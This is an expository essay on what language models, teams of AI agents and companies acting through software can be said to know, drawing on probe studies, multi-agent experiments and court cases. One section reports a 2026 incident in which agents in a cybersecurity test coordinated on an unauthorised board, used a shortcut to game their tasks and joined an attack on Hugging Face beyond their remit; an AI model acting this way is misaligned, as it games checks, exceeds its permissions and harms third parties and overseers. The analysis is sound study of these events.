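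The experiment concerns Robin's beliefs and doesn't test the model's own. Testing those would mean looking for a model that asserts something and, when asked in a fresh conversation, denies believing it. Such a denial would be hard to interpret, because many chatbots have learnt to deny having any beliefs.

### What the model itself has stored

Researchers can study a model's own information without relying on its answers by training a probe on its internal activity, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. Some probes sort sentences into those the model treats as true and those it treats as false. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) examines how such probes respond to context in versions of Llama 2 and OLMo. In one set of items, the model is told that a picture is correctly described as "Four children are playing in some water". The probe should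 then rate "The children are wet" as more likely to be true. If an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters replaces the description, the rating shouldn't change.

The probes mostly responded to relevant sentences, but irrelevant ones often changed their output too. Still, the activity they read seems to affect the model's processing. When the researchers shifted the model's representation of the first sentence towards "true" or "false", its representation of the second tended to change accordingly.

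Critics have pointed out that even a steady probe might pick up the wrong party's belief, such as what most people think or what someone mentioned in the text would think. Schouten and colleagues kept named people out of their sentences to reduce this risk. They also describe work by Zhu and others, who deliberately studied the beliefs of people in a text. Using short stories about a character with a true or false belief, Zhu's team could decode both what the character believed and what was actually true. The models they studied evidently kept some record of the difference, which fits the good results for Mary.

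These probes test whether a model treats a whole sentence as true, not whether it has stored the fact under a person or under a form of words. The *reversal curse*, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023, is more direct evidence about how models store facts. They trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", where A was a name and B a description that fitted only that person. The models could then supply the description when given the name, but generally failed to supply the name when given the description. When the sentence was in the prompt, however, models could easily reverse it.

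The reversal curse is good evidence that these models stored facts in a way that depended on which expression came first. That makes it hard for a model to identify someone by description, but it doesn't show that the name has no link to the person, or that the model has learnt only a sentence. Knowing about someone doesn't require being able to recall a fact about them from either direction. Ralph can't get from "the man at the beach" to "the man in the brown hat", but Kaplan still allowed him beliefs about Ortcutt, because one suitable name is enough. People also remember some things more easily in one direction, such as the alphabet. The people in this experiment were invented, so there was nobody for the names to be linked to anyway.

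Other work has examined whether models distinguish people they have information about from people they don't. In 2024 Javier Ferrando and colleagues reported internal features in Google's Gemma models that respond to familiar names, and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. These features affect whether a model answers, since by strengthening them artificially the researchers could make it refuse a question about someone well known or invent facts about someone who did not exist.

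Recognising a name doesn't require knowing whose it is, however. Someone can be sure they have heard of an actor and still confuse him with another. A feature that responds to every familiar name can't distinguish between two people who share one. It may also fail to respond to an obscure pseudonym of someone who appears often in the model's training data. In that case, it tracks how familiar the name is rather than how much information the model has about the person.

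### A test with two files

The stories of Ralph and Lois Lane would make poor tests because they appear in so many textbooks that a model could recite the standard verdict, much as the models in the Moore experiment seem to have recognised the paradox. A good test therefore needs invented cases. It also needs several wordings of each question, because small changes can affect the answer. Gemma 31B, and Haiku without reasoning, were more willing to accept "but I don't *think* it is" than the original Moorean ending, perhaps because it sounds like "I think it isn't". Finally, GPT-4's perfect score on the de dicto items shows that the test must be designed so that a model can't succeed through a fixed habit of answering.

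Files suit this purpose, since a model with the right tools can deal with them directly. Let the model open a file called draft-3 and read it. In half the trials, another program then swaps the names of draft-3 and draft-8, and the model sees a log of the change. It now receives one of two instructions. The right file to delete, by its current name, is:

| Instruction | Names unchanged | Names swapped |
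|---|---|---|
| Delete the file you read earlier | draft-3 | draft-8 |
| Delete the file now called draft-3 | draft-3 | draft-3 |

A model that always picks the file by name gets three of the four cases right, and so does a model that always deletes the file it read, whatever that file is now called. An average of 75% would therefore mean very little. Only a model that gets both swapped cases right has distinguished the file from its name.

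The experimenter should vary the names, the order of the log entries and the wording of the instructions, but keep the length of the files and the amount the model has to read the same. In the unchanged trials, the log should also record a swap, between two other files, so that the model can't tell the trials apart by whether the log mentions a swap. The two drafts should have the same text. Otherwise the model could look for the file that contains a certain paragraph, which might lead it to a copy.

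A similar test could use people a model has learnt about only in training. Researchers would train the model on invented biographies in which two people share a name and a third goes by two names. They would then test whether the model keeps facts about the two namesakes separate, and whether it can use facts learnt under one of the third person's names to answer questions about the other, once it is told that both names belong to the same person. The control would be a model trained on the same facts with a different name for every biography.

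Passing would show that a model can tell things apart and keep track of them when their names change. A latitudinarian could still say that the model had merely used a better description, such as "the file I opened first". Kaplan would also ask where the model got that description, which in this case comes from having opened the file.

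## What does a team of AI agents know?

Developers often split a large job among several AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions, tools and record of what it has seen. One agent might read network logs while another reads error reports, and together they may have enough information to find a fault. Such teams are convenient for studying group knowledge because an experimenter can decide exactly what to tell each member.

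### The hidden-profile task

In 1985 the social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a task, now called a *hidden profile*, that tests whether a group can pool its information. All members receive the same set of facts, which favours a wrong option. Each member also receives information that nobody else has, and only all the facts together point to the right option. As *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) explains, a group can't solve this by voting or by averaging its members' preferences. If everyone starts with the same wrong preference, both methods will select the wrong option.

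*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which a team of four must choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has well-stocked hotels, that East Town lies through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has a school without privacy and a mudslide on its walking trails. Each member also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts count against the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

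Before they talk, each member knows that one of the three places is the best choice, but none of them knows which one. If we assume that the facts they hold between them settle the question, the group has distributed knowledge that North Hill is best. As with account 17, pooling these facts would turn de dicto knowledge into de re knowledge, but only if someone mentions the dam.

Li and colleagues gave 65 such tasks to teams of three or four agents, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. They also gave three of the tasks to people. The table shows how often individual members chose correctly.

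| | With their own facts | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, the same 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| All 15 models, 65 tasks | 8–22% | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best team | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

The gap between the first and last columns is partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them, and Li and colleagues kept only those that its agents usually failed when each had only its own facts and usually solved when given all the facts. It is more informative to look at how much of the gap discussion closed, which on the three shared tasks was about 54% for people and 31% for GPT-4.1.

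Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably make better teams. A team of GPT-5 agents with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower than GPT-5 did when given all the facts. We can't infer from these results how well the best agents of late 2026 would do, since they are newer than the models tested.

To find out where pooling failed, Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. So the agents could draw the right conclusion from the facts but had not shared them. Merely asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was much less effective, with a score of only 46.7% on three tasks. Weaker teams tended to agree on an option before anyone had mentioned a private fact. Larger teams seemed to gain less from discussion, which added 35 points in teams of three and less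 than one point in teams of seven, though the decline was uneven and most team sizes had only five to seven tasks.

A milder remedy also worked, raising GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80% even though nobody had told the agents that their facts differed. Each agent spent two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Then all of them summed up the evidence and voted.

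This result fits Hiller and Randall's view that a group's knowledge depends on having a structure designed to obtain it, since the agents started with the same facts in both conditions and only the procedure changed. A summative account can explain the result equally well, because the procedure works by letting the members themselves learn the answer. A test that separates the two accounts would need a program to combine the facts and order the evacuation before any agent had read the result.

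### Failures after the facts are out

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, found that teams of agents often failed even after exchanging data. They divided the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list or sorting it, among teams of 2 to 100 agents. The instructions described the structure of the task, which gave the agents good reason to exchange data, and they did. Yet the best of three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded only 36.9% of the time, and the other two succeeded 16.9% and 8.2% of the time. With GPT-OSS-120B, even teams of two lost between 15% and 49% of the success rate of a single agent that had all the data.

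Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often have enough information but can't integrate it. Their main evidence is that teams did better on a measure of partial success than on full success. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% on the partial measure but fully succeeded only 62% of the time.

This evidence is weaker than the forced-disclosure test. On the easiest tasks, the partial score is the proportion of agents whose answers are close enough to the right one, while full success requires every agent to submit the right answer. A team in which nine out of ten agents found the largest number would score 90% and still fail. Some of its agents knew the answer, so the problem may have been in passing it on to the rest. On the hardest tasks, teams of 50 or more scored only 8–16% on the partial measure, as one would also expect if most of the data never reached most agents.

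The two experiments probably disagree about the stage of failure because they set different problems. In the evacuation task, the conclusion is easy to draw from the four private facts, but nothing shows the agents that they need to ask each other. When agents sort a divided list, that need is obvious, but the work is hard. The failure counts in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) suggest that withheld information is only a small part of the problem. Of 456 records in which agents communicated or deliberated badly, 29 involved poor information sharing, 98 involved agents who interpreted the task or its terms differently, and 156 involved evidence or reasoning that the team ignored or barely challenged. These proportions would change with the tasks, and a test built around private facts will produce more failures to share them.

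Agents can't always disclose everything, either. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) points out that they may have more data than they can send, or data that the others can't read. It considers letting them exchange only the actions they propose. This requires little communication, but if all four agents propose East Town, none of them learns about the dam. The paper suggests that agents would also have to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret each other's.

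### How artificial teams differ from human ones

The members of an artificial team are often copies of one model, with the same weights, so if the model knows something from training, every member knows it. If the members also know that they are copies, their shared knowledge may come close to common knowledge. A summative account works well for such facts, but less well for what the agents have read since they started. The teams in both experiments consisted of copies but still failed to pool their information. An agent may be able to predict how its copy would reason, but it can't tell from this what its copy has read.

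Agreement between copies of an agent is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent agents. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, their majority is right no more often than a single agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists such correlated errors among the causes of *false consensus*. So even on a summative account, another copy's agreement is not necessarily a further reason to credit the team with knowledge.

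Many teams share a memory, such as a folder of notes that all of them can read. This favours Bird's account, because a note can guide later work even when no running agent has its content in mind. Distributed knowledge is harder to apply here, as it was to Bird's library, because we have to decide whether the folder counts as a member. But agents may not use the information they can access. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, teams that shared files usually did worse than teams that broadcast their messages, although they exchanged similar amounts of information. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 32% of the time with files and 40% with broadcasts.

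Shared notes also make it harder to apply Kallestrup's distinction between remembering something and merely being disposed to believe it once one finds it. An agent with a long job may save notes in a file and reread them later. If this counts as remembering, it is not obvious why reading a note written by another copy of the agent should count only as finding something out. Kallestrup could answer that the agent doesn't remember in either case.

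Agents may know each other only by a role or a *handle*, a name used in messages. A planner may know that the reviewer has approved a file without knowing which running agent was the reviewer. This knowledge is de dicto, and it calls for a logic with non-rigid names. In some systems, a main agent writes a *role prompt* for each sub-agent, and *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tests whether these prompts give each sub-agent the right information to start with.

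Handles can also be unreliable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that where nobody has the authority to issue identities, an agent can misbehave and come back under a new one. Two messages that confirm a result may then come from the same agent. A team that counts handles could conclude that most of its members know something when only one of them has checked it.

Finally, agents in a team start and stop, but the usual definitions of distributed and common knowledge apply to a fixed set of agents. When one agent's run ends, the remaining members no longer have distributed knowledge of what it alone had seen. On an account based on organisation, the team can keep this knowledge if the agent left notes and its successor can find them. A new copy of the same model doesn't replace the notes, because it has the old agent's training but no record of what that agent saw during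 its run.

### Is the team an agent?

Some of these accounts require the team itself to be an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that both companies and AI systems can have the beliefs, goals and capacity to act that he and Pettit require of an agent. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence whose "hardware" is social instead of electronic.

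List thinks that to be an agent is to meet the three conditions, and that successfully interpreting something as an agent is good evidence that it is one. An interpretationist would say that being an agent is just being successfully interpretable as one. The two tests will often give the same result, since a system that meets the conditions should be easier to predict when we treat it as an agent.

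List also notes that a company's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes and its organisation, whereas an AI system's designers only help to cause its attitudes. A *team* of AI agents seems to belong with companies, because it consists of agents whose attitudes help to make up its own. The problem of the board and the bridge therefore arises for it too. Three AI agents that vote on two premises and a conclusion can reach inconsistent results, just as three people can.

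According to List, a group isn't an agent just because its members work together. Workers on strike act jointly, but each remains a separate agent. We have reason to regard an organised group as an agent in addition to its members only if we can't explain its behaviour well without doing so.

### What did the agents of July 2026 know?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents instead exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

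One can describe the knower in this case in several ways. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the actions to "models", while METR writes about agents and often about "the board". The choice matters because copies of the same model can know different things. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also available to the public, and most or all of the others ran on one internal research model. What an agent read on the board was in the record of its own run, not in the model's weights, so a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that was helping a member of the public that day knew nothing about it.

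The accounts of group knowledge also give different answers for different things the agents might have known. Three examples show this.

**A shortcut worked.** Many agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. One agent suggested a shortcut to the expected answers, and another tested it on its own task and reported that it worked. On a simple summative account, the board knew that the shortcut worked only once enough agents had read and understood the report. The message log alone can't show that they did. Sulc (2026) points out in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* that a message from one agent to another does not establish that the second understood it. The agents had distributed knowledge that the shortcut worked as soon as one of them knew it, even before that agent told anyone.

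The case fits Bird's conditions fairly well. The report was true, other agents could find it, and they used it in further work. It is less clear that the board had a mechanism for keeping falsehoods out. Agents sometimes repeated each other's tests, but that may have been some agents' habit more than a feature of the board.

The shortcut was probably not common knowledge, because there were so many messages that no agent could be sure which ones the others had read. But anyone who used the board knew that it existed and could work out that every other user knew this too. The board's existence could therefore be common knowledge among "the users of the board", under the definition that Bílková and colleagues give for groups with unknown members, even though no agent knew who all the users were.

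The agents had inferred from a published paper about the test that a grader would read their records and fail them for using the shortcut. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Their belief was false, so it was not knowledge on any account of group knowledge, however many of them held it. Their agreement added little support for the belief, because most of them were copies of one model and they relied on the same paper and each other's messages.

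Like Hob and Nob, the agents shared a focus on something that did not exist, because nothing fit the description "the grader that will read our records". But there was a real scoring program, and one could also say the agents falsely believed *of that program* that it would check how they got their answers. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked, so at least some of the agents realised they had more to learn about it.

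**The attack was outside their tasks.** METR reports that agents recognised this in their written reasoning and joined anyway. This is the easiest case for a summative account, since each agent could work it out from its own instructions. It doesn't follow that the agents jointly accepted it as the board's view, which Gilbert would require for a group belief. An agent could recognise the limit privately and post only about its work.

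The evidence for this last claim, about what the agents recognised, is weaker because METR's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents, copies of one of the models involved, to read the records. The team had six days on site and over a thousand very long records. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

The July agents generally did not have the trouble that Li and colleagues found in their teams. On the first evening, many of their messages were questions and requests, and agents with the same task looked for each other to compare notes. They were stuck and could see that others were working on similar problems, so they had an obvious reason to ask. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because similar models working on similar tasks share a lot of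 context.

The board's membership also changed. The agent that started the board later met a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer chose a handle that would distinguish it from the founder, and the founder passed on its notes. Some agents' memories were also reset to an earlier state, while their messages stayed on the board. After a reset, an agent could find a discovery there that it had made but no longer remembered. This resembles a version of the Dr N. case in which Dr N. lives long enough to forget the article and then finds it in the library.

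By early 12 July, all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped running. Anything that only they had worked out and never posted was lost to the remaining agents. But their posts were still on the board, and on Bird's account the group could still know what those posts contained, as long as some remaining agents could find and use that information.

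It is harder to say whether the board was ever an agent in List's sense. It had coordinators who assigned work, and conventions for claiming a task or telling others to stop. Some agents risked failing their own tests so that others could learn from the result. But METR can explain much of this through the individual agents, who expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Their coordination also sometimes broke down into conflict. The board as a whole seems closer to a very large strike than to a company, though some teams within it may have been organised enough to count as agents.

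## Whose knowledge counts when a company acts through software?

Courts regularly have to decide what somebody knew. Many crimes require that a person acted knowingly, and a contract can fail if one side knew that the other was making a mistake. Judges rarely use the terms de re and de dicto, but some of their cases depend on the same distinction.

### Did he know that the number was somebody's?

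In 2000, Ignacio Flores-Figueroa, a Mexican citizen, gave a US employer a false name, a false Social Security number and a counterfeit registration card to get a job. The numbers did not belong to any real person. In 2006 he presented new counterfeit cards in his own name, but with numbers that belonged to other people. US law adds two years in prison for anyone who, while committing certain other crimes, "knowingly" uses "a means of identification of another person" without authority. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered whether the law required him to know that the numbers belonged to other people.

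Let n be a number he used, f Flores-Figueroa, and B(n, x) "n belongs to another person, x". Besides knowing that he was using n, the law could require any of these:

- ∃x B(n, x): the number in fact belongs to somebody.
- K_f ∃x B(n, x): he knows that it belongs to somebody.
- ∃x K_f B(n, x): there is somebody he knows it belongs to.

The government argued that the first was enough, but all nine justices required the second. Three invented defendants show the difference:

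| | Belongs to somebody | Knows that it does | Knows whose it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes up a number that happens to be Ines's | yes | no | no |
| Buys a list of stolen numbers without names | yes | yes | no |
| Takes Ines's bank statement from her bin | yes | yes | yes |

The government's reading would cover all three, while the Court's leaves out the first. On the government's reading, the crime required only something like Ann's awareness of the police car outside the museum. She was aware of the car but didn't know it was a police car.

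The majority relied mainly on ordinary English. Suppose Smith sends a bank draft to Tegucigalpa. If we say "Smith sent a bank draft to the capital of Honduras", we say almost nothing about whether he knows that Tegucigalpa is the capital. But "Smith knowingly sent a bank draft to the capital of Honduras" suggests that he does, because the adverb makes the description part of what he knows.

Justice Alito agreed with the result but thought English less regular than this. If we hear that a mugger knowingly assaulted two people, an employee of one company and a jogger from a certain town, we don't assume that he knew where they worked or lived. Appeal courts have also held that a defendant can be guilty of knowingly transporting a minor across state lines for prostitution without knowing the minor's age. So the word "knowingly" alone doesn't determine which descriptions a defendant must know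 to be true.

Alito's other argument seems stronger. If someone makes up a number without knowing whether it belongs to anyone, the government's reading makes two years in prison depend on chance. The government could answer that luck affects punishment elsewhere, and that the number's owner may suffer regardless of what the user knew. It also worried that knowledge would be hard to prove, because many defendants don't care whether their papers are real or invented. The Court accepted that some cases would be difficult, but held that this could not outweigh the wording of the law.

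### Adding up what employees know

On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough handed a teller at a branch of the Bank of New England two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 within 15 days, and wilfully failing to do so was a crime. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. The jury acquitted McDonough and two head tellers but convicted the bank on 31 counts.

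In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld a trial judge's instruction on what a bank knows. The judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", as long as they knew it within the scope of their jobs. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all three parts. The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The court reasoned that companies divide their operations and their knowledge into small parts, and can't plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had put the parts together.

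This is close to distributed knowledge. If account 17 were at this bank, the bank would know that Smith launders money, although neither of its offices would. The court supported its view by saying that a corporation's acts are simply the acts of its employees. That sounds like a summative account, but the court's view lets a corporation know something that no employee knows, which a summative account would not allow.

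The doctrine is easier to defend as a rule about responsibility. A company decides how to divide its work, so letting it escape a duty because of that division seems unfair. But then the company's fault is that it failed to put the parts together, and the bank was right that this looks more like negligence than knowledge. The objection is strongest in a large company where nobody had any reason to connect the parts.

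The instruction had an important limit, because the bank also had to act wilfully and the judge didn't let the jury combine several innocent purposes into a bad one. The jury had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". To judge indifference, the jury had to consider how the bank informed its staff about the law, checked their work and responded to warnings. Adding up what the employees knew can't establish indifference, because it depends on how the bank worked as an organisation.

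The jury also probably didn't need to add up what different employees knew. A former teller testified that Patricia Murphy, a head teller, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". The bank had also sent all its branch managers and head tellers a memo saying they must report multiple transactions by one customer totalling more than $10,000 in a day. The jury acquitted Murphy of aiding the offence, but that doesn't mean it thought she knew nothing. So the case is weak evidence that courts will convict a company when no employee knew what it was doing wrong.

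In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected a similar instruction in a civil fraud case against a government contractor, Science Applications International Corporation. It held that pooling employees' knowledge would make a company liable for a lesser degree of fault than the statute required.

The 1987 instruction counts only what employees know. Suppose a program had flagged McDonough's withdrawals and nobody had read the warning. Hiller and Randall could say that the bank knew, as the police department in their example did when its computer combined the officers' reports. The jury could not have reached that result by adding up the employees' knowledge, because the program isn't an employee.

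### Thirteen trades in the night

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where people traded cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin (BTC) and Ethereum (ETH). It was also the main trader supplying offers there. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that generated its own offers. The program could no longer retrieve prices from elsewhere and stopped making new offers in the ETH/BTC market, so the list of available offers gradually shrank.

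By 19 April the list of offers was so short that Quoine's system calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ETH for them at the best price available. Another trader, B2C2, used a program that normally based its prices on the other offers on the exchange. When there were too few, the program used a price of 10 BTC for 1 ETH, which its designer, the B2C2 director Maxime Boonen, had set in advance. The market price was about 0.04 BTC. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ETH for 3,093 BTC, about 250 times the roughly 12 BTC it would have received at the market price.

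Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms said filled orders were irreversible. Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew of the mistake. Judges can also set a contract aside under *equity*, a more flexible body of rules, if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

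But no human knew about the trades when they happened. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal therefore considered what the programmer knew. B2C2's program was *deterministic*, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so they thought the relevant knowledge belonged to the person who had decided what it would do.

The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judge for this approach, since no programmer can foresee a particular future mistake. The majority replied that the law is concerned with a *type* of mistake. Under its test, the court asks whether the programmer, when writing the program, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

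Let D(x) mean "x is a trade at the fallback price", M(x) "the buyer makes x by mistake" and b Boonen. If x can stand for future trades as well as past ones, we can distinguish three claims:

- ¬K_b ¬∃x(D(x) ∧ M(x)): as far as Boonen knows, some trade at this price may rest on a mistake.
- K_b ∀x(D(x) → M(x)): he knows that every trade at this price will rest on a mistake.
- ∃x(D(x) ∧ K_b M(x)): there is a particular trade that he knows rests on a mistake.

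The first was true when Boonen wrote the program. The trial judge found he was aware that an error, his own or someone else's, was one possible cause of such a trade. The second was false because he also allowed for very unusual market conditions in which someone might pay that price deliberately. The third could not yet be true because he could not have had any of the 13 trades in mind.

The majority's test requires either that the programmer had the second kind of knowledge or that a reasonable programmer would have had it, and Boonen met neither condition. The judges also accepted that he had included the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it twice, from a very high number to 50 BTC and then to 10, which does not suggest that he meant it as a trap.

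Knowledge gained after the program was written could also count, but only up to the moment of the trade. If Boonen had noticed on 18 April that offers were disappearing and had left the program running to profit from the fault, B2C2 might have lost. There was no evidence that he had noticed. At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". By then he had the third kind of knowledge, of 13 actual trades, but the majority of the judges considered it too late to count.

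B2C2 won on the contract claim. The majority also held that the buyers were mistaken about whether the exchange was working properly, not about a term of the contract. That holding was enough to defeat the claim that the contracts were void, so that part of the result did not depend on what Boonen knew.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, the fifth judge, thought it wrong to judge the trades only by what Boonen could have foreseen. A court could then grant relief only if Boonen had foreseen these very trades, which is impossible, or had known that *every* trade at his price would be a mistake, which is very demanding. Read literally, the majority's test lets off a programmer who expects 99 out of 100 such trades to be mistakes, because he knows of one other way they could happen.

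Mance proposed to ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades would have thought. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". Such a trader would, in his view, obviously have recognised an error, because B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that nothing extraordinary had happened in the wider market. He would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades, since B2C2 recognised the error as soon as it saw them and nobody suggested that reversing them would harm B2C2 or anyone else. He compared B2C2 to a man who had bought a car and, through the seller's mistake, also received a valuable number plate. In that case, Mance had held that a buyer who insisted on keeping the plate should pay for it.

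Mance imagines a trader who has the facts needed to rule out the innocent explanations, then asks what that trader would know about these particular trades. For his test, it doesn't matter that nobody knew this at the time. The majority called a similar argument by Quoine "wholly artificial". The parties had agreed to trade through programs without knowing in advance whether they would make a contract or at what price, and they had not reserved a right to check the result.

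Mance's test seems to give the fairer result when the price is 250 times the market price. It would be harder to apply at three times the market price, where reasonable traders might disagree about whether something had gone wrong. Reversing a trade can also quickly become complicated. Before Quoine acted, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges, though nobody relied on this as a reason to let the trades stand.

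### When the program sets its own price

The majority confined its approach to deterministic programs, but determinism isn't quite the right test. A trained neural network with fixed weights also gives the same output for the same input, unless someone adds randomness. The inquiry was possible because Boonen had chosen the price himself and could explain why. The law firm Kingsley Napley suggests that the case might have been much harder if the software had set its own price limits. The trial judge also expected the law to develop further, especially for a computer that one could describe as having "a mind of its own".

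Suppose a trading system learns by trial and error to ask for enormous prices when there are few other offers, because a faulty program occasionally accepts them. Its developers did not foresee this, so they neither knew that only mistaken buyers would accept nor intended to exploit anyone. Under the majority's test, the company would keep its profits unless the developers should have known, so it would have a reason not to find out what its system had learnt.

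The majority's reasoning partly prevents this. Under it, what the person *running* a program learns before a trade counts, so a company that discovers the pattern and lets it continue can't plead the developers' ignorance. A court might also decide that a reasonable developer would have tested how the system behaves when offers run out, though it would still have to find unconscionable conduct. The American idea of flagrant indifference would fit a company that deliberately avoids such tests, but it comes from criminal law, so a court would have to adapt it to contracts.

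On List and Pettit's account of belief, the system might have knowledge of its own. That would help only if the system knew the fact under the description that the law requires. But it could learn that high prices bring in money when offers are scarce without representing why anyone pays them. It would then know that these offers are profitable but not that the buyers are mistaken, much as someone can know an identity number without knowing that it belongs to anybody.

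Boonen designed nearly all of B2C2's software himself. In a larger company, one employee might know the fallback price while another knows that the exchange is failing. Together they would know enough to see that the coming trades will be based on mistakes. Even if a court combined their knowledge, it would still have to find that someone was trying to take advantage of the mistake, and the combined knowledge can't establish that purpose.

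Mance's test needs no change for a learning system, because it doesn't depend on finding a person whose knowledge explains what the program did. But it comes from a dissent, and it deals with reversing a contract. It would not help a court decide whether a company had knowingly committed a crime.

In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, raised the difficulty of applying mental requirements to AI but proposed no reforms. It also mentioned the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, as companies have. That might give an injured party someone to sue, but a court would still need a way to decide what the system knew.
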